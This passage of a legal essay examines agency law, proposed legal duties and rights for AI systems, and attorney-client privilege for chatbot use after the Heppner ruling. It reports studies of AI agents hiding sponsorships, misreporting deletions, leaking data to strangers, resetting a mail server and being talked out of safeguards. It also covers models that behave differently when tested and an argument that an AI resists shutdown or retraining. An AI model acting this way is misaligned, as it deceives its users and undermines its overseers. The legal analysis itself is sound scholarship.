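On loyalty, they cite a 2026 study by Wu and others of 23 language models. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Lior had expected few conflicts of interest, because a machine has no interests of its own, and was more worried about excessive loyalty. She cites an account of humanoid robots that were asked to touch the left ear with the right hand and mostly tried to move the hand through the head. The sponsored recommendations show that she was too optimistic about conflicts of interest, because a system with no interests of its own can still serve a sponsor's.

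An AI system can also serve a stranger's interests. Shapira and others, whom Cheong and colleagues cite, describe AI agents that handed over 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records because someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.

The duty of disclosure assumes that agents can report accurately on themselves. In another of Shapira's cases, an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. AI agents are also bad at estimating the computing resources they will use, which can vary up to 30-fold between one model's attempts at the same coding task.

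Care is harder to assess because no profession has set a standard for AI agents. A court can ask what a competent surgeon would have done, but AI benchmarks only rank models against each other. Some failures would be careless by any standard, as when an agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email. Kolt adds that because agency law expects more of specialists, large developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave that work to companies with fewer resources.

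The duty of obedience requires an agent to follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones. AI agents sometimes overlook the limits their users set, and people can often persuade them to ignore their safeguards. The agents also struggle to identify who is instructing them. One gave administrator access to someone who had merely copied the owner's display name.

Some of this evidence will soon be out of date. The figures Desai and Riedl cite for Claude's coding show how fast competence can improve, although a study of 14 leading agents found that reliability had improved less than accuracy over 18 months. The problem of telling the principal from a stranger is more basic, because the model processes the principal's instructions and a stranger's email in the same way, as text.

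However, an agent who breaks a duty is still an agent, as a lawyer is when she leaks her client's secrets. The law has rules about loyalty because agents are not always loyal. Software cannot be an agent under current law because it cannot owe the duties at all. This objection defeats the literal version of the position and any suggestion that users may trust an AI agent as they would trust a lawyer. The law could still place the duties on a company, as Ayres and Balkin would do when software performs a fiduciary's work. Cheong and colleagues themselves mention the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which imposes such duties on advisory firms.

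Complete loyalty to the user might not even be desirable. Cheong and colleagues warn that a system that ignored its developer's safety rules to please its user would be an "AI henchman". In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose addressing this danger by designing AI agents to obey the law.

### Several principals, or none

A human agent may have more than one principal, but the law assumes that someone can identify them. Cheong and colleagues point out that with an AI agent, the companies that train the model, host it and write the software around it all influence what it does. The user often has no contract with most of these companies and cannot see or change much of what they have done.

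Lior compares two ways of identifying the principal. Israel's Agency Law focuses on the task, which suggests that the principal is whoever sent the agent to do it. American law focuses on control, which suggests that the principal is whoever was best able to monitor and guide the agent. Lior prefers the control test and would apply it case by case.

The two tests can identify different principals. When a retailer's shopping assistant buys the wrong laptop, the principal is the customer under the task test, because the customer asked for a laptop, and the retailer or the developer under the control test. For an injury, control seems the better test, because it puts the cost on someone who could have prevented the accident. For a purchase, the task is at least as natural a starting point. The law might therefore need different principals for the same system, depending on the purpose.

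Another option is to stop looking for a single principal. Ayres and Balkin would assign separate, role-specific duties to the company that pretrains a model, the company that fine-tunes it and the company that offers it to the public. This is sensible where liability depends on fault. But where someone is liable without fault, rules are still needed to determine who pays or how to divide the damages.

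Relying on control also creates a bad incentive. Oliver, whom Kolt again quotes, warns that operators could avoid liability by leaving their systems unsupervised, since a principal is less likely to be liable for a more independent agent. Existing law partly prevents this, because an employer's liability depends on its right to control the work, whether or not it uses that right. A company could still try to give up that right by contract.

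The many-principals objection is therefore stronger than the others. Agency law sets out the consequences of having a principal, but a court or legislature must first decide which company in a chain is the principal. This is easier when one company both develops the model and offers the agent. OpenAI, for example, developed the model behind Operator and released the web-browsing agent to the public in January 2025, so the main candidates are OpenAI and the user. Cheong and colleagues think the detailed tests for employers' liability fit AI badly, but they accept the underlying idea that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

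A system might also act for nobody in particular. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, accepted that existing machines were agents or instruments of the people and companies behind them, but thought that fully autonomous ones might be different. Kolt quotes Jonathan Zittrain, who compares AI agents that nobody can identify or switch off to space junk, satellites that someone put into orbit and then forgot. But even a forgotten satellite had an owner who launched it. A rule that made whoever started an AI agent liable for it would give its victims someone to sue, if the agent's records showed who started it.

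## The case for giving AI systems duties or legal personality

Even when records show who started an AI agent, that person may have no money, and a lawsuit comes too late to stop the agent from breaking the law. Some scholars would therefore apply legal rules to the system itself, either by giving it duties but no rights or by making it a limited kind of legal person with assets to pay for at least some of the harm it causes.

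In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law whatever their formal status, which is a reason to take both proposals seriously. The start-up founder's agents might breach a website's terms of service while doing market research, or mislead investors with a glowing forecast. They may also start to use the law, for instance by buying a licence for data. They cannot go to court over a broken contract, but they could hire a human to help, and websites already exist where they can do so.

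This point is about behaviour and does not show that an AI system owes anyone a duty. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, since no law currently applies to either.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would change this by making AI agents "legal actors". The law would attribute an agent's conduct to the agent itself and impose duties on it, without having to give it any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for infants, who have rights but very few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that duties make sense for anything that can reason about them and adjust its behaviour, as language models to some extent can. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but they think that if a knife could perceive that its holder was about to commit murder, and could retract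 its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", under which developers would design AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. A sceptic of giving AI systems legal duties could answer that the law should simply require manufacturers to build them that way, and in practice the proposal amounts to much the same thing. Programmers would not have to translate statutes into code, because models can now read the statutes. The proposal would prioritise core constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, and might leave an agent free to run some legal risk where the law is unclear.

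The case is strongest for AI agents used by governments. Suppose a police chief orders an AI agent to read a critic's private email without a warrant. A human officer might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but software built only to serve its user would have neither reason to refuse. The critic may also be unable to win damages, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state.

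O'Keefe considers the simpler alternative of asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Kolt notes that California and New York already use this comparison in laws on advanced AI models, which refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. O'Keefe objects that the comparison will become strained, because an AI agent may copy itself, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase its own memory. The comparison also fails for any rule written only for AI, since no human could break such a rule.

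O'Keefe's other argument responds to Seng and Tan's objection that software cannot commit the wrong for which an employer would be liable. If software had real duties, it could breach them, so the delivery company would be liable for its robot's carelessness even if it had tested the robot well. But the law could reach the same result without giving the robot real duties, by judging it by the standard of a careful courier. O'Keefe accepts that this is possible and argues only that real duties would be tidier.

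### Enforcing a duty against something that cannot pay

O'Keefe and colleagues would enforce an AI system's duties through people, because fining software that owns nothing has no effect. The law could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, make deployers strictly liable when their agents break it, and penalise anyone who knowingly uses a lawless agent. If such an agent tricked someone into a bad contract, that person could cancel it.

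They doubt that lawsuits would be enough, because violations may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and companies can arrange their affairs so that they have little to lose. They would require agents used for government work to pass a test of law-following before deployment. They are less sure about private companies, which might only have to disclose how reliably their agents obey the law. Hardware could also help if chips ran only certified agents.

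Kolt points out that AI systems often recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes testing less reliable. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a further concern that an agent that had learned that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman. It also reports that people tend to resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules.

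The larger gap for an injured person is that most of these rules target companies that supply or use lawless agents. O'Keefe and colleagues treat liability as a separate question when an agent designed to obey the law breaks it by mistake. The victim would still need to prove negligence or rely on a rule like the one that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that enslaved people had duties but no rights under American law, which is an uncomfortable precedent for giving AI systems duties alone. They reject slavery as a model, but concede that people may be strongly tempted to grant AI agents rights once the agents are important to the economy. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a less troubling parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. Spanish tax law, for example,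 can treat an inheritance as a taxpayer before anyone has accepted it. This shows that duties do not require legal personality, but an inheritance has assets from which to pay the tax.

### Trade as an alternative to conflict

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that duties alone would not restrain the systems that most worry its authors. If a system's goals conflict with its owner's, it already expects the owner to switch it off, so the threat of punishment adds little deterrence. O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on designing systems to follow the law than on punishing them. The two groups therefore disagree partly about whether developers can make very capable systems law-abiding.

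Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider AI systems that match humans at most economically valuable work. Their argument assumes that such a system has goals that conflict with human ones, reasons strategically about how humans will respond, and is moderately powerful, meaning that it might win a conflict with humanity, but only with some losses and risk to itself. The argument does not require the system to be conscious.

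Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so the developer has a reason to shut the system down or retrain it. Either would prevent the system from achieving its goals, so the system has a reason to resist.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If humans and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

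A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Smaller contracts could work, because either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 units to each, which is more than a successful attack would be worth. The system would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it. Salib and Goldstein think it probably would not need political rights.

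The numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300 units, and attacking is better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. That is plausible if the two sides trade many times a day, but the result then depends on how often they trade and how patient they are.

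Trade also does not guarantee peace. A side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 units instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this and hope that granting rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein support the argument with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in one experiment Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to AI systems, which might need human labour less each year. They reply that even a system better than humans at everything would have limited computing power, and would gain by leaving lower-value work, such as maintaining data centres, to humans. They concede that a system powerful enough to defeat humans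 without losses would have no such reason to keep the peace.

Rights could help a system become that powerful, because it could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or its own improvement. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights on the condition that the system not use its wealth in ways that increase its ability to harm humans. Kolt is more wary, because companies have used their legal recognition to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest.

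Giving an AI system rights need not rule out an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law, which often has to balance one person's rights against another's, would let humans shut down a dangerous system that had rights, subject to procedural safeguards. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that humans can take a system offline temporarily without permanent harm. The safeguards are important to Salib and Goldstein's argument because a system whose owner could still use the switch at will would again have a reason to strike first.

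### What personality does to a loss

Salib and Goldstein's main concern is catastrophe, but their proposal would also affect ordinary accidents. An AI system with money could pay damages, and it would have something to lose, which partly answers the objection that sanctions cannot deter software. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies already have the rights they propose for AI systems.

Company law also shows the danger, because a company's creditors can normally claim only what the company has. In *Salomon*, a bootmaker had sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, he did not have to pay its debts, and its unsecured creditors got nothing. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi in New York sued a shareholder in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum $10,000 of insurance.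 New York's highest court held that these facts were not enough to make him personally liable.

A delivery business could limit its liability by using robots that were legal persons. Suppose each robot owned nothing but itself, and one worth $5,000 injured someone, causing $500,000 in damages. If the robot alone were liable, the victim could recover at most $5,000. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would also become a real defence if chatbots were legal persons.

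Whether this happens depends on whether the system's liability replaces or adds to the liability of the people behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues insist that duties for AI agents should not relieve developers and users of responsibility. A legislature that granted AI systems personality could likewise keep those people liable, and could require every AI person to hold insurance. But it can require insurance without creating a legal person, as it does when it requires drivers to insure their cars. Compensation is therefore a weak reason for creating AI persons. Salib and Goldstein's reason is better, but it applies only to systems that plan strategically and care about keeping what they own.

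Identifying the new legal person would also be hard. A company has a single entry in a register, whereas a model can run as thousands of copies. O'Keefe notes that courts would need rules for when copies count as the same actor. Without such rules, a system that owed a large sum might leave the debt with one copy and carry on business through another.

The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper treats legal personality for AI systems as a radical option and does not recommend it. The Commission recognises that personality could fill some liability gaps and might encourage innovation, but warns that developers could use AI systems to shield themselves from liability. Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems qualified and how those systems would hold money. The Commission suspects that current systems are not advanced enough to justify the change, but thinks AI is developing quickly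 enough to make the option worth discussing now.

### Electronic persons and the laws against them

In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes a related proposal to let robots hold assets so that courts could fine them as they fine companies.

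The Commission never proposed electronic personality. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, and the following year an expert group advising the Commission concluded that it was unnecessary because existing persons could bear the liability. In October 2020 the Parliament changed course and stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its obligations on the people and organisations that supply and use AI.

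Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of "person" in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues do not count a legal actor with duties but no rights as a legal person, so these statutes would not necessarily prevent a legislature from adopting their proposal. The statutes also do not settle who pays when an AI system causes harm.

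They also do not clearly prevent software from using a company's legal personality. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki's suggestion that someone could put an algorithm in charge of a limited liability company. The company would be the legal person, but the algorithm would in effect exercise the company's rights to own property and make contracts. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, sought to prevent this by barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers.

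## Whether a chatbot can count as a lawyer's agent under attorney-client privilege

A statute that denies AI systems legal personality does not settle whether attorney-client privilege protects what people confide to them. Judge Rakoff refused that protection in *Heppner*. American courts generally look for a communication between a client and a lawyer, made for the purpose of legal advice, that the client meant to keep confidential and did keep confidential.

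Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (*Stanford Law Review Online*, September 2026), give the usual justification for attorney-client privilege, that a lawyer can advise well only if the client speaks frankly. Because the privilege also keeps relevant evidence from judges and juries, courts read it narrowly and make the person who claims it prove that it applies.

A chatbot is not a lawyer, but the privilege has long covered some conversations with other non-lawyers, such as secretaries, interpreters and accountants. The dispute is over whether it can also cover conversations with a chatbot.

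### The accountant in the tax lawyers' office

The leading authority is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), Judge Henry Friendly's opinion for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Kovel, a former tax inspector with accounting skills, worked for a law firm. A grand jury investigating one of the firm's clients asked Kovel why the client had sent him a statement of his assets and debts. Kovel refused to answer, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. Kovel argued that anything a client told a law firm's employee was privileged, while the government argued that nothing a client told an accountant could be.

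Friendly rejected both positions by analogy to interpreters. A client who speaks no English might tell his story through an interpreter chosen by the lawyer, or through one he brought himself. The lawyer might know a little of the language and keep a more fluent employee in the room. Or the lawyer might send the client to someone who speaks the language, interviews the client and writes a summary. Friendly saw no good reason to treat these cases differently. He added that accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers, so an accountant's presence should not destroy the privilege when it is "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the consultation between client and lawyer.

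The privilege applies only if the client wants the lawyer's advice, not just accounting work or the accountant's own opinion. It does not cover what a client tells his own accountant before consulting a lawyer, but it does cover a client whose lawyer sends him to an accountant. Friendly admitted that this line might look arbitrary. In a footnote, he left open whether the privilege applies when an accountant acts as the client's own agent in passing information to the lawyer. He remarked that trial judges could hardly leave such decisions to computers, and sent the case back for more fact-finding.

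Later courts have kept the exception narrow. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the Second Circuit described the accountant's role under *Kovel* as clarifying communications between client and lawyer, and it refused to protect conversations with an investment banker about a deal's tax consequences. In *Cavallaro v. United States* (2002), the First Circuit required help that was "nearly indispensable" or served some specialised purpose, not help that was merely convenient.

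### Heppner's 31 documents

Bradley Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, a public company that sold bonds to small investors. In October 2025 a federal grand jury in Manhattan indicted him on charges of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home in early November, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had created them earlier that year, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning he was the target of the investigation. The documents outlined a defence strategy and possible arguments about the facts and the law.

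Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had given Claude information he had learned from his lawyers, had created the documents in order to talk to the lawyers, and had later shared the contents with them. But the lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. The prosecutors agreed to set the documents aside unread until the judge ruled.

Judge Rakoff ruled for the government at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026). He believed that no American court had faced the question before. He found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of the privilege's elements.

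Rakoff's first ground was that Claude is not a lawyer, and a conversation about law between two non-lawyers is not privileged. He thought this alone defeated the claim. His second ground was that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, given the privacy policy that Claude's users accept.

Rakoff considered the third ground, purpose, a closer call because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. But since Heppner had acted on his own initiative, Rakoff answered, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, and Claude disclaims giving any. When the prosecutors tested this, Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner either, because a document that is not privileged in the client's hands does not become privileged when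 a lawyer receives it.

This treatment of purpose is odd, because Heppner's claim would have failed even if he had wanted legal advice from Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and *Kovel* does not protect a client who wants the helper's opinion instead of the lawyer's. The more useful question under *Kovel* is whether he used Claude to get better advice from his lawyers, and his lawyers said he was doing roughly that.

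### An outsider, a program and a possible agent

In a footnote about the information that came from Heppner's lawyers, Rakoff treated both Claude and Anthropic as outsiders, so that sharing the information with them waived any privilege in it. But he also wrote, citing *Kovel*, that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent.

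Rakoff also considered a third description, from commentators who had argued that Claude is just software, and that typing into it is no more a communication than typing into an online word processor. He replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged. If anything, he thought, the comparison weakened Heppner's claim, because every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, and a user cannot have one with a program. He took that last point from Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege* (November 2025).

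The first two descriptions are compatible if the classification depends on whom the program was helping and how. An accountant is an outsider when a client consults him without the lawyer, but the same accountant is part of the lawyer's team when the lawyer brings him in. Rakoff wrote only that Claude might function "in a manner akin to" a legal agent, which does not make it one in the Restatement's sense. His description is close to Chopra and White's idea of a "constructive agent".

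Rakoff's remark does not bind later courts, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude, and it is unclear how much such a direction would help. It might answer the objection that Claude is not a lawyer, because *Kovel* covers helpers who are not lawyers. But the same privacy policy would apply whoever suggested using the account, so a lawyer who wanted to rely on the remark would also need to read the provider's terms. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* warns that a lawyer's direction will have to be genuine and documented, and that relabelling a client's own research afterwards will not work.

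### What the privacy terms do to confidentiality

Under the policy in force when Heppner used Claude, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's answers and trained on both. It also reserved the right to share data with third parties, including regulators, and to disclose personal data in connection with disputes and litigation. Rakoff stressed that it could do so without a subpoena. He also cited a January 2026 ruling by another judge in his district, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. That ruling found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily share with a chatbot company and that the company keeps in the normal course of business. A client's private notes for a lawyer might have been treated differently, but Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude.

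Roth and Wexler think this asks too much of clients. Clients usually need only take reasonable steps to keep a communication confidential. The privilege still protects someone who confides in an impostor she reasonably believes is a lawyer, and clients don't have to check their homes for wiretaps before calling a lawyer. Most state ethics opinions also let lawyers use cloud services if they take reasonable steps to protect client information. Roth and Wexler doubt that training a chatbot on client conversations would ever lead it to reveal incriminating details about a named client to another user.

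The point about training is persuasive, but it answers only half of Rakoff's concern. A company that may give conversations to regulators or to other parties in a lawsuit could disclose the details that matter, with the client's name attached. Roth and Wexler say that the law does not expect clients to study the technical fine print of an online service. That is fair to many users, although they can read a privacy policy, unlike a hidden wiretap.

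If a provider promised not to train on conversations or disclose them voluntarily, little of this ground for denying privilege would remain. Robbins objects that providers can change their terms and may have to answer lawful demands for stored data whatever they have promised. But email providers may also have to answer such demands, and clients and lawyers use email every day without losing the privilege.

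### The work-product ruling

Heppner also claimed protection for work product, meaning material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Rakoff rejected the claim, even assuming that Heppner had litigation in mind. He read the Second Circuit's decisions to mean that the doctrine protects a lawyer's thinking. It therefore covers what lawyers and their agents prepare, and sometimes a client's papers that would reveal the lawyer's strategy. Heppner had worked on his own initiative, so he was not acting as his lawyers' agent. His lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but had not reflected it when he wrote them.

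Heppner relied on *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision in which a magistrate judge in the same district protected a litigant's own messages about her case without requiring that a lawyer had told her to write them. Rakoff disagreed with that decision, which did not bind him. Heppner also cited a federal criminal rule under which documents made by the defendant are exempt from pretrial discovery. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply, because the FBI had seized the documents under a search warrant and the government had never asked for them in discovery.

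Roth and Wexler think this part of the ruling is wrong, because the federal rules of both civil and criminal procedure expressly protect material that a party prepares. Their textual argument is the stronger one. But they acknowledge that the Fifth Circuit held in 1981 that a client's own materials do not qualify, and they cite a 2017 Alabama decision that denied protection to notes a defendant had emailed to himself about topics to raise with his lawyers. They also accept that the government could carry out its warrant anyway and might have shown a substantial need for the documents.

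This holding did not depend on whether Claude is a tool or a person. On Rakoff's reasoning, a notebook that Heppner had filled on his own initiative would also have been unprotected. The nature of the chatbot mattered more in *Warner*, where the litigant had no lawyer and the other side argued that using ChatGPT had forfeited the protection.

### Relationship, tool or necessity

Robbins, a law professor at American University, argued against a new privilege for conversations with AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated in June 2025. He thinks the law protects relationships rather than functions. Nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, for example, even though they can do an accountant's sums. A lawyer owes duties to the client and faces discipline for betraying a secret, but no bar can admit or punish an AI system. Robbins also agrees with the Restatement that software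 cannot be an agent.

He reads *Kovel* as covering only helpers who enable a lawyer to give advice, so it does not protect someone who consults a chatbot without a lawyer. If a law firm runs an AI system in its own secure environment and a lawyer directs its use, he thinks the ordinary rules already cover it. For other sensitive conversations, he wants legislatures to limit what companies may keep and disclose. He also fears that a new privilege would let people shield damaging material from disclosure by running it through a chatbot.

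These are good arguments against a special privilege for AI, but they are weaker when the client already has a lawyer, because the client then has a trusting human relationship with that lawyer. The privilege can survive the use of an interpreter who has no law licence and owes the client no fiduciary duties. In a 2005 case that Roth and Wexler cite, a federal court in Washington protected a client's notes in Farsi, although his son-in-law was in the room as an improvised interpreter when the client discussed them with his lawyer. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, read Rakoff's decision as meaning that a defendant who used an AI translator would not keep the privilege. It is hard to see what purpose of the privilege would justify protecting a client who relies on his son-in-law but not one who relies on a program.

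Elizabeth Guo's *United States v. Heppner* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review Blog, treats the chatbot as a tool. As Roth and Wexler describe her argument, a client who confidentially uses a chatbot to prepare for a conversation with a lawyer is like one who uses a notepad, and does not have to show that the help was necessary. Guo cites cases in which courts protected notes that clients had made for their lawyers in Google Docs and Google Slides, and nobody in those cases thought it mattered that the software was not a lawyer. This is a good answer to Rakoff's point that word processors confer no privilege, because the protection depends on the client's purpose in writing the notes.

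Guo's approach runs into difficulty because a chatbot answers its user. Roth and Wexler object that clients use chatbots to acquire expertise as well as to record their own thoughts. They also argue that the approach would protect entirely gratuitous prompts while doing little to improve legal services. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's decision for a similar reason.

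Law professors Roth and Wexler think courts should start by asking whether the exchange was necessary to get legal services from the client's lawyer, as they already do with human helpers, rather than whether the chatbot is a tool or a person. A client might show that she needed the chatbot to organise information or to put an idea into words a lawyer would understand. Their test would not protect every exchange, and the privilege already has an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. They suggest that chatbots may deserve an easier test than human experts because they fall somewhere between Google Docs and an accountant, but they do not commit to this.

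Roth and Wexler also argue that the test has never depended on whether the client or the lawyer directed the exchange. They are right that it does not matter who hires the helper. Friendly allowed for an interpreter whom the client brings along, and in a 2020 case the Second Circuit protected communications that included a consulting firm the client had retained. But Friendly also refused to protect a client who goes to his own accountant first. Heppner's position was slightly different, because he already had lawyers when he used Claude and says he meant to take the results to them. That is close to the case Friendly left open in his footnote, so *Kovel* does not clearly settle whether Heppner is protected. Roth and Wexler concede that he might have lost under their test too.

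Roth and Wexler's most ambitious claim concerns overworked public defenders, some of whom have refused new cases at the risk of going to jail for contempt. These defenders lack time, whereas the lawyer in *Kovel* lacked a skill. Roth and Wexler reply that the two shortages are the same, because a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting or Farsi. But almost any help saves a lawyer time, so a court that fully accepted this argument would have trouble keeping the rule that convenience alone does not justify privilege.

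Commentators also disagree about waiver, the loss of a protection through conduct inconsistent with it. Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2026 that telling Claude something does not waive any protection, because Claude is not a person. Roth and Wexler respond with the example of a bank robber who confesses to his lawyer and then writes the confession in his diary. Writing the diary does not waive the privilege for the conversation with the lawyer, but the police can still read the diary. In their view, Rakoff likewise held that the exchanges with Claude were never privileged, not that they waived any protection.

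That is accurate for the main ruling, but it leaves out a footnote in which Rakoff said that Heppner had waived any privilege in the information he got from his lawyers when he gave it to Claude and Anthropic. McCormack and Klapper do have something to object to in that footnote. The footnote could matter more than the rest of the opinion to a client who types in what her lawyer told her, because the other side might then argue that the lawyer's advice is no longer privileged either.

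### A timeline and a second opinion

Suppose a pharmacist is under investigation for false insurance claims. On her own initiative, she asks a consumer chatbot to turn her 60 pages of scattered notes into a timeline for her lawyer. The lawyer reads the timeline and advises her to plead guilty to a lesser charge. She pastes the advice into the chatbot and asks whether it is sound.

On Robbins's reading, neither conversation is likely to be privileged, because the chatbot owes her no duties and she, not her lawyer, brought it in. The timeline might have a stronger claim to privilege if her lawyer had asked her to prepare it on the firm's own system.

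If the chatbot is a tool, as Guo argues, the timeline is like a document that the pharmacist typed up for her lawyer, and it is privileged as long as she kept it confidential. The second opinion is harder to classify. She may have wanted it to help her prepare questions for her next meeting, which makes it more like note-taking, but the chatbot also assessed the plea offer, which goes beyond recording her own thoughts.

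Roth and Wexler's test might also protect the timeline, because organising information for a lawyer is one of their examples. The pharmacist would have to show that she reasonably believed she needed the help, perhaps with a sworn statement from her lawyer that the notes were unusable as they stood. A court that followed *Cavallaro* could still decide that the chatbot had only saved her time. The second opinion would usually not be protected. She would have a better chance if her lawyer had too many cases and had not been able to research the charge, but *Kovel* would still count against her because she was asking for the chatbot's advice rather than her lawyer's.

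Rakoff's approach would protect neither conversation, and the second could harm the pharmacist more because she pasted privileged advice into it. Privilege for the second opinion is doubtful under all these approaches, so they differ mainly on the timeline. Advocate Magazine's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* makes a similar distinction. It considers privilege claims strongest when the client used AI to organise facts or draft questions for a lawyer, especially at the lawyer's direction, and weakest when a client who had a lawyer used a consumer chatbot as a substitute. It also argues that California law gives clients stronger arguments than federal law does. So the pharmacist's chances may depend partly on which court hears the case.

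### Later cases and a possible appeal

Investigators can get a defendant's chatbot conversations from the provider as well as from the defendant's own devices. In *United States v. Kim*, a 2026 case from the same federal district as *Heppner*, prosecutors sought a defendant's ChatGPT prompts through a warrant directed at OpenAI. According to Roth and Wexler, the defence asked the court in June to quash the warrant, arguing that the prompts were connected with communications with counsel and meant to facilitate legal services. The court refused on 22 June. Roth and Wexler cite the order for the general rule that privilege does not stop the government from seizing material under a valid warrant. Privilege can still limit what investigators may read afterwards, and prosecutors often use a separate team to filter out privileged documents. On that reading, *Kim* does not settle whether such prompts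 are privileged.

At the end of June, Amiram Gil (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court, unlike Rakoff, had protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. The Hebrew word Gil uses can mean either privilege or work-product protection, so the decision may not conflict directly with Rakoff's view of privilege.

Even after Heppner lost the privilege, the jury would not necessarily see his documents. Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER* reports that Rakoff suggested at the February hearing that using them at trial could be problematic. On 7 May 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced in *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud* that a jury had convicted Heppner after a three-week trial. Their account of the evidence mentions backdated documents and falsified board minutes but not Claude.

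The court postponed Heppner's 21 October sentencing without setting a new date. Kelly (2026), in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, reports that Heppner has changed lawyers and plans to appeal. A federal defendant normally cannot appeal until sentenced. If Heppner then challenges the privilege ruling, the Second Circuit could decide whether *Kovel* covers a client who used a chatbot without his lawyers' direction, though he would normally also have to show that the documents could have affected the verdict.

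## Whether using a chatbot discloses a litigant's work product

A litigant who cannot claim privilege for chatbot conversations may still be able to withhold them from the other side as work product. Heppner failed at this too, because he had used Claude without his lawyers' direction. But other American judges who considered the question in the first half of 2026 mostly sided with the chatbot user.

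Schwegmann and Barnes (2026), in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect*, explain that a court must first decide whether a chatbot conversation is work product, and then whether the litigant waived the protection by sharing the conversation with a company such as OpenAI. Judge Rakoff rejected Heppner's work-product claim at the first step, so he didn't decide the waiver question.

### What the rules cover

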